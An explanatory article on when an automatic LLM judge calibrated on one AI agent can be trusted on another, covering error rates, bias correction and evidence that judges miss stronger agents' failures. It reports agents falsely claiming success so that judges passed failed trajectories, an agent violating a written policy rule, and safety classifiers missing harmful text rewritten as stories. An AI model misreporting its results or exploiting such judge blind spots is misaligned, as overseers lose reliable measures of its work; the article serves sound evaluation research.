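# Reusing an evaluator across AI agents: when a grader tuned on one agent can be trusted on another

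## What it means to reuse an evaluator

An AI agent is a language model together with its instructions, its tools and the code around it. It carries out tasks in several steps, such as looking up an order and changing the address, or editing a file and running a test. Developers need to know how often an agent succeeds. Having people read every attempt is slow and expensive, so many teams leave most of the scoring to an automatic evaluator, often a second language model with a grading prompt. A good evaluator takes work to build, so a team that has tuned one on the labelled output of one agent will usually want to reuse it on the next. The new scores mean the same thing as the old ones only if the evaluator makes the same mistakes, about as often, on the new agent's work.

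A retailer has a customer-service agent, A. Staff check several hundred of A's conversations against the order database and mark each one a success or a failure. The team then writes a prompt that asks a language model for the probability that the agent handled the request correctly, and revises the prompt until these scores closely match the staff's marks. It sets 0.7 as the passing score and records how often the resulting verdicts are wrong. Months later, a vendor offers a different agent, B. Nobody has labelled any of B's conversations, but the evaluator already exists, so the team runs B on the same tasks and uses the evaluator to estimate B's success rate.

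### What the team carries over

The team has carried up to three things over from A to B, and each can fail independently. The first is the prompt, including any rubric. Its wording reflects disagreements that came up over A's conversations, so if B fails in ways that A never did, the rubric may not cover them. The second is the pass threshold. The team chose 0.7 because that score separated A's successes from its failures. If B writes more fluently and gets higher scores for work of the same quality, 0.7 is too lenient for B. The third, if the team uses one, is a statistical correction that estimates B's true success rate from its raw score, using the error rates measured on A.

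The correction is the hardest of these to reuse because it requires the judge's error rates to be the same on B as on A. The prompt and threshold are good enough for reporting B's success rate if the verdicts on B are accurate. If the judge were more accurate on B than on A, the raw score would be closer to the truth, but the corrected score would still be off because the correction would adjust for errors the judge no longer makes.

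### Terms, and one agent worked through

An *evaluator* is a rule, a trained model or a prompted language model that scores an agent's work automatically. A *judge* is an evaluator that is a prompted language model. A *trajectory* is the full record of one attempt at a task, including messages, tool calls and results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide for engineers, points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the surrounding code together. A new version of an agent therefore counts as another agent, even if it keeps its name and only the model has changed.

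A *reference label* is the verdict that a team treats as correct. It may come from tests, a database check or human experts. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by announcing a booking, and the verdict depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. Reference labels also contain errors. In Jiapeng Li's *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), two experts agreed on 89.3% of the 84 web-agent trajectories they had both labelled.

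*Calibration* means using reference labels to tune an evaluator's prompt or threshold, or to correct its scores. *Transfer* means that an evaluator calibrated on one agent is as accurate on another, by the measure of accuracy that matters for the decision.

Two rates describe a judge's mistakes. The *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and the *false-positive rate* (FPR), or rate of false acceptance, is the share of real failures that it accepts. Suppose agent A truly succeeds on 60% of its attempts, and the retailer's judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 20% on A's work. Out of 1,000 attempts:

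| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Real failures | 80 | 320 | 400 |
| All attempts | 620 | 380 | 1,000 |

The *judged rate*, the share of attempts that the judge accepts, is 62%. The general relation appears in Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. The judge accepts a share TPR of the successes and a share FPR of the failures, and collecting terms gives

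judged rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true success rate.

The difference TPR − FPR is the *Youden index*, J. For agent A, J is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70, and the judged rate is 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.62, as in the table.

The judge gets 140 of 1,000 attempts wrong, but the judged success rate of 62% is close to the true rate of 60% because the two kinds of mistake almost cancel at this success rate. With the same TPR and FPR, an agent that truly succeeded 30% of the time would get a judged rate of 41%, and one that succeeded 90% of the time would get 83%. Lee and colleagues show that, in general, an imperfect judge with constant error rates overstates weak performance and understates strong performance. The retailer's judge switches from overstating to understating at a true success rate of about 67%. A judge whose error rates stay the same can therefore be nearly right about A and well off about B.

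J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that carries no information. It is a better summary than plain accuracy because it does not depend on how often the agent succeeds. A judge that accepts everything is 90% accurate on an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, but its J is 0. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* that J is the right criterion for choosing a judge to compare models. Balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and the share of failures rejected, is J on another scale, so a J of 0.70 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 0.85. Jiapeng Li notes that their analysis assumes the judge's error rates are stable across the models being compared.

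### The assumption that a fixed judge has fixed error rates

Reuse relies on that stability, though teams rarely say so. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that the probability of each verdict, given the true label, is the same on the calibration data as on the data under test. They justify this by the common practice of using the same judge and prompting strategy for both. That practice is a good reason to think the judge has not changed, but a much weaker reason to think its error rates have not, because they depend on both the judge and the work being judged. Lee and colleagues note that response length and style may influence a verdict, and they discuss a version of the assumption that allows for these factors.

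A judge's error rate can depend on which agent it is grading. Jiapeng Li had three judges grade patches from 35 coding agents, using the same prompt and the same 250 issues for every agent. The issues came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents repair real software projects and the projects' tests are used to check the repairs. GPT-6 Sol accepted between 2% and 69% of an agent's failed patches, depending on the agent, and Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted between 7.5% and 95%. The extremes are rough because some agents had few failed patches, but acceptance rates still differed between agents when Li compared only patches for the same issue with the same outcome.

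A judge's J can be similar for two models in one subject and very different in another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had one judge, Gemma 4 31B, mark the exam answers of two small language models. These were single answers, which are simpler to mark than an agent's trajectory. In mathematics the judge's J was 0.64 on one model and 0.67 on the other, a difference well within the sampling error. In biology it was 0.18 and 0.53. A team that had checked transfer in mathematics and then relied on it in biology would have been badly wrong, even though the judge and both models were the same. A team can therefore certify a judge as transferable only for particular agents on a particular kind of task.

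### Uniform and differential error

If the error rates are the same for both agents, FPR cancels when one judged rate is subtracted from the other, and the judged difference equals J times the true difference. With J at 0.70, a true lead of 10 points shows up as 7. The team may need more tasks to detect the lead, but only sampling noise could make it prefer the wrong agent. Statisticians call this case non-differential misclassification, and Jiapeng Li traces the analysis to Bross in 1954 and Copeland and colleagues in 1977.

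*Differential error* is evaluator error whose rate depends on which agent produced the work. It can widen or narrow the judged gap between two agents by an amount that doesn't depend on the true gap. It is therefore most dangerous for a *close pair*, two agents whose true success rates differ by only a few percentage points. If the true lead is 3 points and J is 0.70, uniform error leaves a judged lead of 2.1 points, and a differential error of more than 2.1 points in the other direction reverses it.

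An evaluator can reverse wide gaps too. Jiapeng Li tested four judges on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations in which the final state of a database determines success. On the retail tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in 71.1% of attempts and GPT-4o in 62.0%. Verdicts from one judge, GPT-6 Sol, put GPT-4o ahead by 17.8 points, with a 95% interval of 11.8 to 24.1. Much of the discrepancy came from Claude repeatedly doing something that the written policy forbids but the database check ignores. The other three judges correctly put Claude ahead, but by 11.3 to 21.1 points instead of 9.1. This widening is also a sign that a judge's errors differ between agents, since uniform error can only narrow a gap.

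Jiapeng Li distinguishes two meanings of "the same error rates". A judge may have equal overall TPR and FPR on both agents, or it may treat any two trajectories with the same task and outcome alike, whichever agent produced them. Neither implies the other. If B solves everything that A solves, plus some tasks whose solutions are hard to recognise as correct, the judge's overall TPR will be lower on B even though it does not grade B's work differently. A team needs to know which of these explains the gap if it wants to repair the judge, but not if it only wants B's success rate, because the formula uses the overall rates.

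### A changed judge and changed input

Engineers already have tools for detecting when a judge has drifted, but those tools cannot detect failures of transfer. Y. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, notes that a judge is often a model behind another company's interface, where a silent update or an edit to the scoring prompt can change how it scores. When scores fall, the team cannot tell whether the product got worse or the judge got stricter. Y. Li's remedy is a set of anchors, which are fixed items with human labels that the current judge re-scores at regular intervals. Because the items and labels never change, only a change in the judge can shift its agreement with them. In a test where a newer Gemini model replaced an older one as judge, the monitor attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs.

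But the anchors are old work, so they don't test the judge on B's conversations. Suppose the retailer's judge is unchanged but mistakes some harmless feature of those conversations for failure. Scores fall, agreement on the anchors holds steady, and under Y. Li's rule the monitor reports that the system has drifted. That is true, since the agent is different, but the team will read it as a fall in quality. The opposite case is worse. If B's failures look more convincing than A's did, scores may rise or stay level, and the monitor raises no alarm. Jiapeng Li concludes that anchors show whether a judge is stable, but not whether it is valid on the outputs being compared. Pinning the judge to one model version has the same limit.

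### The precedent in medicine

A version of this problem has been known in medicine for decades. Doctors call the TPR *sensitivity*, which is the share of people with a disease whom a test identifies. *Specificity*, or 1 − FPR, is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears. Doctors learn that the meaning of a positive result depends on how common the disease is, but sensitivity and specificity are generally treated as fixed properties of the test.

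In 1978 Ransohoff and Feinstein observed that a clinical study can misrepresent how a test will perform in practice if it includes too narrow a range of people with or without the disease. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain why in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*. Most diseases range from clearly absent to clearly present, and a test makes most of its mistakes near the dividing line, so its error rates depend on how many of the people tested are borderline cases. A pregnancy test would appear more accurate in an antenatal clinic, among women who are plainly pregnant and companions who very likely are not, than in the wider community, where some women are in the first weeks of pregnancy. The paper also gives a hypothetical test for bacterial infection, whose sensitivity and specificity are both 97% in a study of hospital patients but 72%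 and 92% in the general population. If a family doctor's patient has a 10% chance of infection before the test, a positive result raises it to 78% using the hospital figures and 50% using the general-population figures.

The effect is common in real data. Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, analysed 6,909 studies of diagnostic accuracy from 552 meta-analyses. In the quarter of studies where the disease was most common, the odds that a test correctly identified a sick person were 47% higher than in the quarter where it was rarest, and the odds that it correctly cleared a healthy person were 53% lower. Earlier and smaller studies had reported shifts of up to 40 percentage points. Murad and colleagues suggest that prevalence is a proxy for the mix of patients rather than the cause of the shift, and that imperfect reference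 standards may contribute. Only 14 of the 92 systematic reviews they drew on had discussed the spectrum effect as a possible influence on accuracy.

An agent's success rate corresponds to prevalence, and its mix of clean solutions, near misses and obvious failures corresponds to the range of patients. Usher-Smith and colleagues advise developing and evaluating a test on the population in which doctors will use it. For the retailer, that would mean labelling some of B's conversations.

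### Where reuse happens

Version upgrades are the most routine case. Anthropic recommends running automated evaluations on every agent change and model upgrade, with only occasional human review once a judge agrees closely with experts, so a judge can easily score versions whose work nobody has labelled. In a vendor comparison, a buyer scores rival products with an evaluator tuned on the buyer's current agent. A leaderboard organiser applies one evaluator to every submission, including agents that did not exist when the organiser calibrated it. A developer who trains an agent on an evaluator's verdicts changes the agent with every update, so the evaluator soon scores an agent that no one has calibrated it on.

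## Why the same evaluator makes different mistakes on different agents

The same judge can have a different error rate on a new agent if that agent fails in less obvious ways than the old one, follows different procedures, or makes more of the mistakes the judge would make itself. Most of the direct evidence on agents comes from a single study, and some of the best evidence on why this happens comes from simpler experiments with single answers.

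### The main source of evidence

Jiapeng Li tested fixed judges on three kinds of agent work, of which coding was the largest part. All 35 coding agents run on mini-SWE-agent, a minimal program that gives a language model command-line access, so they differ mainly in the model, its reasoning settings and the version of the program. They solved between 20.0% and 77.6% of the 250 SWE-bench Verified issues. The judges read the issue and the agent's patch, but not the tests or the rest of the trajectory. With only this information, they were lenient. For the median agent, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted about 66% of failed patches, and GPT-6 Sol accepted 40%.

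The customer-service part uses τ-bench. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each made four attempts at 155 tasks, 108 for a retailer and 47 for an airline. Four judges then graded all 1,240 conversations, with the company's written policy in the prompt. The third part reanalyses 1,106 trajectories of four web agents from *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), using the published verdicts of experts and output of 15 automatic evaluators. After these analyses were complete, Jiapeng Li ran the three coding judges on eight configurations of OpenHands, another coding agent, using the same 250 issues.

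A fourth coding judge, Claude Opus 5.5, stopped responding after giving 87% of its verdicts, so the main coding results use only the other three. The code and individual verdicts are private, so outsiders cannot check the analysis. The comparisons are also observational. Because the agents are public submissions that differ in many ways, a correlation between an agent's ability and a judge's errors can't show what would happen if ability alone changed.

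The reference labels also contain errors. Jiapeng Li gave another model, GPT-5.5, a sample of patches along with the maintainers' own fix and tests, but withheld the test results and the judges' verdicts. GPT-5.5 agreed with the judges on 41 of the 175 sampled patches that had failed the tests but that most judges had accepted, so perhaps a quarter of those apparent false acceptances are really mistakes in the tests. The estimate is rough, since GPT-5.5 may make the same mistakes as the judges and human review of the patches was still pending.

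### Stronger agents' failures are harder to catch

The more capable the agent was, the larger the share of its failed patches the judges accepted. Comparing false-positive rates alone would not show that capability is the reason, because a strong agent fails mostly on hard issues, while a weak one also fails on easy issues. A judge might accept more of the strong agent's failures only because patches for hard issues are harder to judge.

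Jiapeng Li controls for issue difficulty by comparing failures on the same issue. Suppose ten agents fail an issue, and the judge accepts agent A's patch and three of the other nine. A's acceptance rate is 100% and the others' is 33%, so A's is 67 points higher. Averaging these differences over every issue that A failed gives A's *within-task contrast*, which is positive if the judge is more lenient towards A's failures than towards other agents' failures on the same issues.

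Ranking the 35 agents by this contrast gives nearly the same order as ranking them by success rate. The rank correlation (1 for identical orderings, 0 for unrelated ones) was between 0.76 and 0.87 depending on the judge, with a mean of 0.82. The contrast was 21 to 26 points higher for the stronger half of the agents than for the weaker half. The judges also accepted more of the stronger agents' successes, but this acceptance rate rose more slowly, so the judges got worse at telling success from failure (measured by the Youden index, J) as the agents got better.

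The eight OpenHands configurations gave a mean correlation of 0.94. Jiapeng Li planned this check after seeing the first result and reused the same issues, so it shows that the pattern extends beyond mini-SWE-agent, but not that it holds on new tasks. The hypothesis came from the web data, where all 15 evaluators accepted failures by the strongest agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, by 5 points on average. All 15 accepted failures by the weakest agent, Llama 3.3, less often, by 6.7 points. The web data cover only four agents, too few to establish a trend, so the coding data are important evidence.

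Two checks suggest that the trend is not an artefact. When Jiapeng Li shuffled the verdicts among agents with the same issue and outcome, which removes any link to the agent, the average correlation fell to zero. This suggests that the method would not produce the trend for an impartial judge. The rate at which GPT-5.5 disagreed with the tests was also unrelated to the agent's success rate, which suggests that the tests don't wrongly fail good patches more often when the agent is strong. This second check relies on one model's opinion of the patches.

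A more controlled experiment, in *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), suggests why this happens. Fifteen language models answered problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, then each model graded the answers of all 15 without seeing the correct ones. To compare models fairly on wrong answers, the researchers used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the incorrect mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, and 83% of those by Qwen3-32B, a strong one, with the same prompt and set of problems. Correct answers were much less of a problem. In most pairings of grader and solver, the grader accepted more than 70% of them, and this share rose a little with the solver's ability.

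The difference seems to lie in the kind of mistake the models make. In the examples Zhou and colleagues examined, weak models contradicted themselves or made other errors visible on the surface. Strong models made an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and reasoned consistently from there to a wrong answer. A separate language model counted surface errors in a larger sample and found fewer in the stronger models' work, but it might also have trouble spotting stronger models' errors, so the size of the decline is uncertain. These were single answers, but a patch could fail in a similar way if its code is clean and fixes the symptom described in the issue but misses the underlying fault.

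When Zhou and colleagues used graders to filter out wrong answers, GPT-4o's advantage over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B shrank as the models under test got stronger. Those graders are now old, but the trend also appears for all of the much newer judges in the coding study.

A new version of an agent is usually meant to be more capable than the old one. If it is, a judge reused from the old version will probably miss a larger share of the new version's failures, making the upgrade look better than it is.

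### Habits that the reference label does not count

GPT-6 Sol wrongly gave GPT-4o a 17.8-point lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the retail tasks of τ-bench. Ability can't explain this error, because it favoured GPT-4o, the weaker agent. A recurring pattern in Claude's behaviour caused it.

The policies in τ-bench tell the agent not to call a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, and GPT-4o broke it in 43% of its successful retail conversations. Claude averaged 7.4 violations per successful retail conversation, and GPT-4o averaged 0.5. The database check doesn't detect these violations, but the judging prompt required the agent to follow the policy for a conversation to count as a success, and GPT-6 Sol applied that literally. In one retail conversation, Claude verified the customer's identity, obtained confirmation and made all three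 requested changes correctly. GPT-6 Sol acknowledged all of this in its rationale but still marked the conversation a failure, because Claude had written to the customer in the same turn as a tool call.

The counts suggest that this one rule is enough to account for the bias. Over both kinds of task, GPT-6 Sol rejected 350 of Claude's successful conversations and 236 of GPT-4o's, which the success rates put at about 90% and 68% of their respective successes. A keyword search found that 31.7% of the rationales for rejecting Claude's successes cited the rule, compared with none for GPT-4o. If GPT-6 Sol had accepted those 111 or so conversations, it would have rejected 61% of Claude's successes, a smaller share than GPT-4o's. Some of them might still have failed on other grounds, and a judge's stated reason doesn't prove what produced its verdict. Jiapeng Li also looked for the explanation only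 after seeing the reversal. However, the counts of mixed turns come from the conversations themselves, not from the judge's rationales.

The other three judges had the same prompt and policy, but their errors favoured Claude. They accepted Claude's failed conversations more often than GPT-4o's failures on the same tasks, by 17 to 23 points. On the airline tasks, GPT-4o was 2 points behind Claude, a difference that could easily have been chance, but the judge Claude Opus 5.5 put it 12 points behind. The effect of an agent's habit on its scores therefore depends on how the particular judge treats that habit, and a team that changes judges may replace one bias with the opposite one.

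Whether GPT-6 Sol was wrong depends on what the operator wants. If the rule about turns matters, the database check is a poor reference and many of Claude's "successes" were failures. Jiapeng Li regards this as a product decision that has to come before calibration. But a team that calibrates on only one agent may never realize it has this decision to make. The retailer's staff mark conversations against the order database, while the judge's prompt might also mention the policy. If agent A always follows the policy, both standards give the same results on A's work, and the team has no reason to notice that they differ until it evaluates agent B.

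Rule-based evaluators have a similar weakness. Many benchmarks for web agents use a script that compares the agent's answer, or the page it ends on, with a stored solution. Lù and colleagues found that such scripts accepted only 55.9% of the trajectories that experts considered successful. In one task, the agent must find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that replies with a full sentence naming Acadia National Park fails, because the script accepts only the park's name. An agent that tends to answer in full sentences will have more of its successes rejected than a terse one.

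The success rates on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on self-hosted copies of common kinds of website, show how uneven the errors can be:

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o as judge | Rule-based check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The rule-based check counted a little over half as many successes for Claude as the experts did, and almost 90% as many for Qwen. The GPT-4o judge overcounted successes, most of all for Qwen. Both ranked Qwen above the GPT-4o agent, whereas the experts had GPT-4o 9 points ahead. Each agent made fewer than 100 attempts, so the gaps are approximate. But agreement between a judge and a script is weak evidence that a ranking is right, even when the two tend to err in opposite directions.

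### Agents that resemble the judge

The evidence is mixed on whether a judge favours agents built on its own model or on one from the same company. In the web data, Jiapeng Li made 14 comparisons between a judge and an agent of the same family, and three showed a detectable difference. A Claude judge accepted Claude's failures 5.7 points more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, and a Qwen judge accepted Qwen's successes 10.8 points more often. But the Llama judge accepted Llama's failures 7.9 points *less* often. Every other judge also accepted Llama's failures less often. On τ-bench, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol each favoured the agent from their own company, while GPT-5 mini, which is also from OpenAI, favoured Claude. Bodhwani and colleagues (2026), however, found same-family inflation in a comparison of 25 agents.

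A ranking alone can't show whether a judge favors agents built on its own model, because that requires human labels for each agent's work. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge agents that operate a desktop computer, including one built on GPT-5.6 Sol itself. That agent ranked fifth, behind four Claude models, and the paper takes this as easing the concern about self-preference. But the agent scored 74.8% and the leader 77.7%, so the judge could have inflated the agent's score by several points and still placed it fifth. The ranking also depends on the measure. The three GPT-5.6 agents took the top three places by the share of feasible subgoals completed, though they may have earned them.

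Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, took a more informative approach, which was to measure resemblance directly and ignore brand names. Two models resemble each other, on their definition, if they give the same answers more often than their accuracy alone would lead one to expect. Two models that are both 90% accurate will agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts that expected agreement:

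resemblance = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The similarity score is 0 when two models agree no more often than independent models of the same accuracy would, and it approaches 1 as their answers coincide. Two wrong answers count as agreement only if they are the same. The score uses the probability each model assigns to each option, so two models that are nearly tied between the same two options still count as similar even if they pick different ones.

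Goel and colleagues gave 39 models several thousand hard exam questions in two forms. They used the multiple-choice form, which has an answer key, to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to the judges. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers as right or wrong without a key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to it, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Much of that could reflect accuracy, since good judges resemble good models, but the correlations still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was 10 points more accurate on the multiple-choice form.

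The paper compares this to the way human interviewers favour candidates like themselves, but it could also happen without any preference for familiar prose. A judge without an answer key has to rely on its own beliefs, so if an agent makes a mistake the judge would have made, the judge will mark it correct. Zhou and colleagues observed something close to this in their graders, which tended to solve the problem themselves and compare results. If this is the cause, leaving the judge's own model off a leaderboard isn't a complete remedy, because a model from another company can share its mistakes.

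The effect of shared mistakes may overlap with the effect of ability. Goel and colleagues found that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more alike. A strong agent's failed patch might pass a strong judge because the agent's reasoning is polished, or because the agent and judge overlooked the same thing, and the coding results would look much the same either way. The distinction matters when choosing a judge, because if shared mistakes are the main problem, a judge that makes different mistakes from the agents would help even if it were no more capable.

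Resemblance should matter less when the judge can see what actually happened. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) argues this for web agents, where the judge mainly looks at screenshots of websites rather than model-written text. The expectation is reasonable, but the paper doesn't measure whether it holds.

### Style, and what an agent leaves to read

Two agents can do equally good work and describe it differently. The cleanest test of whether this affects a judge's verdict comes from safety grading, where the judge decides whether a response is harmful. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 responses, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite them as bullet points, news reports and stories while preserving their meaning. People then labelled the rewritten responses without seeing the original labels, and their verdicts matched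 the originals at least 99% of the time, which indicates that the change in style had not changed the correct verdict.

The safety judges were less consistent. One of them, a classifier from the HarmBench project, missed 12% of harmful responses in their original form and 36% when they read like stories. ShieldGemma's miss rate rose from 50% to 70%, and WildGuard's from 2% to 12%. The fourth, LLaMA Guard, erred in the other direction, flagging a few more harmless responses. Bullet points slightly improved the accuracy of all four. The test included only 50 harmful responses, so an increase of 24 points means 12 responses, and the exact figures are not very reliable. The experiment is still useful because only the presentation varied. If two models were equally harmful but one tended to write in a narrative style, three of these four judges would probably rate that one as safer. *A Coin Flip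 for Safety* (2026) uses the term *model shift* for the general problem, in which a safety judge validated on one model's outputs becomes less accurate on another's because the language differs.

Prose style can't fully explain the coding results, because the judges' error rates still varied greatly when they saw only patches. Code has style too, and a patch with tidy names and helpful comments may look more correct than it is, but the study does not measure this effect separately.

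Agents also differ in how much material they give a judge. When Xue and colleagues designed a judge for web agents, they found that OpenAI's Operator did not reveal its intermediate reasoning and that another agent, SeeAct, gave no final answer. A judge that relies on either will have less evidence for some agents than for others. Some judges also read every screenshot in a trajectory, and a long trajectory can exceed the model's input limit. Their judge, WebJudge, first lists what the task requires, then selects the screenshots relevant to those requirements, and ignores the agent's final answer. It agreed with human verdicts about 85% of the time, and its estimates of success rates were off by 3.8 points on average. Those results are good by the standards of the field, but an error of that size could still determine which of two closely matched agents ranks higher.

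The same work suggests how unevenly scores can be inflated. Operator and an open-source agent called Browser Use had both reported success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, a benchmark that uses a language model as its judge. Xue and colleagues built a new benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 live websites, and had at least two people check every attempt. Operator succeeded on 61% of the tasks. Browser Use scored far lower, no better than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024. The judge is only part of the reason for these drops, because WebVoyager's tasks are also easier. An agent that did little more than run a web search and open a result solved 51% of a sample of them, compared with 22% on the new benchmark. The results are therefore consistent with Jiapeng Li's reading that judge error depends on the agent, but they don't measure how much of the inflation came from the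 judge.

### Agents fail on different tasks

A judge's error rate can differ between two agents even if it treats them identically. Suppose a judge accepts 10% of failures on easy tasks and 40% of failures on hard ones, whichever agent produced them. Half of agent A's failures are on easy tasks, so the judge's false-positive rate on A is 25%. Agent B solves most of the easy tasks, and 90% of its failures are on hard ones, so the rate on B is 37%. A team that applied A's rate to B would underestimate B's by 12 percentage points.

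Difficulty also affects how graders judge successes. Zhou and colleagues found that graders recognised correct answers less often on hard problems, while the share of wrong answers they caught had no consistent relation to difficulty. Graders tend to solve the problem themselves first. On hard problems they often get it wrong, then reject a correct answer because it differs from theirs. In a large sample, 39% of the wrongly rejected answers to hard problems involved such a mistake by the grader. A grader will therefore tend to have a lower overall true-positive rate on an agent that solves more of the hard tasks. This lowers the stronger agent's score, while leniency towards its failures raises it, and the overall rates include both effects.

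Jiapeng Li estimated how much of the error in comparisons comes from task mix. Li predicted each agent's judged rate from how the judge treated *other* agents' work with the same task and outcome. An impartial judge should match the prediction apart from noise, so any remaining difference is specific to the agent. For pairs of successive versions of coding agents, the predictable part of the error averaged 3.5 points and the agent-specific part 6.4, so task mix was the smaller part of the problem. For pairs of web agents, the figures were 4.6 and 4.0. The predictable part also includes the narrowing of gaps that any imperfect judge produces, and the two parts can cancel, so they don't add up to the total error. The web estimates are less reliable because, with only four agents, there is sometimes no other trajectory with the same task and outcome to compare against.

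### Two explanations that did not hold up

Agents may mislead judges by claiming success. Lù and colleagues describe an agent that repeatedly failed to apply a required search filter, then stated in its reasoning that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the trajectory. In another case, the agent opened the wrong product page and described it as the right one, and a judge that could not see the screen accepted the description. Xue and colleagues excluded final answers from WebJudge's input partly because they often contained false statements. If some agents make such claims more convincingly than others, that could explain why judges pass their failures more often.

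Jiapeng Li tested the idea with a randomised experiment on 21 coding agents and 100 issues. The judges graded each patch once alone, once with the agent's final message about it, and once with a message the same agent had written about a different issue. The unrelated message was a placebo, since it added text in the agent's style but no relevant claims. Adding the agent's real message changed the acceptance rate of failed patches by −1.5 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash, −0.5 for GPT-5 mini and +0.6 for GPT-6 Sol. None of these changes differs detectably from zero, and the confidence intervals make an increase of more than about 3.5 points unlikely for any judge. The placebo made no detectable difference either.

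This need not contradict the web cases. A judge that has the full patch can check the agent's message against it, while the judge that accepted the wrong product page had only the agent's description of what was on the screen. Self-reports probably do more harm when the judge can't verify them, but the experiment did not test that. It also measured an average, which could hide opposite effects for different agents. There was some sign of this with Gemini, though with so many comparisons it may be chance. Hiding the final message is not enough to make a judge transfer between agents, because the judges in the main coding study never saw one and their errors still depended on the agent.

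The other explanation concerns near misses. One would expect a judge to make most of its mistakes on failures that come close to success, as with the borderline patients in the medical studies. A failure is perhaps more likely to be a near miss if other agents have solved the task. The web data fitted this well. The judges accepted 12.4% of failures on tasks that no other agent had solved, and 23% to 26% on tasks that at least one other agent had solved. Before looking at the verdicts on the coding data, Jiapeng Li wrote down the prediction that they would show the same pattern.

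In the software data, unlike the web data, false acceptance fell as the share of other agents that had solved an issue rose. From issues that none of them had solved to issues that all of them had, it fell by 48 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 38 for GPT-5 mini and 39 for GPT-6 Sol. Adjusting for differences between agents and between software projects roughly halved these drops. In the web data, the link stayed positive after a similar adjustment but was too weak to detect for most evaluators. τ-bench showed no detectable link.

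One possible reason is that when many agents can solve an issue, the judge can also work out what a correct fix looks like, which makes a wrong one easier to reject. The near-miss idea could still be right, because the share of other agents that solved a task reflects the task's difficulty and is only weak evidence of how close a particular patch came to being correct. Testing the idea properly would require measuring how close each failed patch came, for example by the proportion of tests it passes.

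## What an old calibration does to a new agent's score

A team that knows how often its judge errs can estimate the true success rate from the judged rate. The standard formula is exact if the judge's error rates are right. But if the team measured those rates on agent A and applies them to agent B's score, the formula removes one error and enlarges another. In most of the comparisons that researchers have measured, the correction moved the result further from the truth.

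### The correction and the condition for reusing it

The judged rate equals FPR + J × true success rate. Solving for the true rate gives

true success rate = (judged rate − FPR) / J.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For the retailer's agent A, with a judged rate of 62%, an FPR of 20% and a J of 0.70, it gives (0.62 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 0.60, which is A's true success rate.

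Suppose B truly succeeds on 80% of its attempts and the judge's error rates are the same as on A. The judge accepts 90% of B's successes and 20% of its failures, so B's judged rate is 76%. The judged gap between the agents is 14 points, but the true gap is 20. Putting B's judged rate into the formula with A's error rates gives (0.76 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 0.80, so the correction from A recovers the true gap without any labels from B.

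Lee and colleagues allow this reuse, even between agents with very different success rates, if the chance of each verdict depends only on whether the work is correct. In a simulation, the researchers held the true success rate in the test data at 50% and varied the rate in the calibration data from 25% to 75%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased throughout, while the alternatives drifted. But the simulation assumed the condition by giving the judge fixed error rates, so it can't show whether real judges satisfy it.

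Even when the condition holds, the corrected score is less precise than the raw one, because the correction divides the sampling error in the judged rate and in the measured error rates by J. Suppose the retailer has labels for 300 of A's conversations and scores 1,000 of B's, and B's true success rate is also 60%. The variance formula that Lee and colleagues use gives a 95% margin of error of about 7 points for the corrected rate and 3 for the raw one. If the judge's FPR were 60% instead of 20%, J would be 0.30 and the corrected margin would be 17 points.

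### What happens when the error rates change

Let p be B's true success rate. The effect of a change in the judge's error rates on B's judged rate is

d = (change in TPR) × p + (change in FPR) × (1 − p).

If the judge accepts failures at a rate 15 percentage points higher for B than for A, and 40% of B's attempts are failures, then d is 15 × 0.4 = 6 points. B's judged rate is 6 points higher than it would be if the judge had the same error rates on B as on A.

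With FPR and J measured on A, B's judged rate is therefore FPR + J × p + d. Subtracting A's judged rate gives

judged gap = J × true gap + d,

and subtracting the true gap from that gives the error in the raw comparison:

raw error = d − (1 − J) × true gap.

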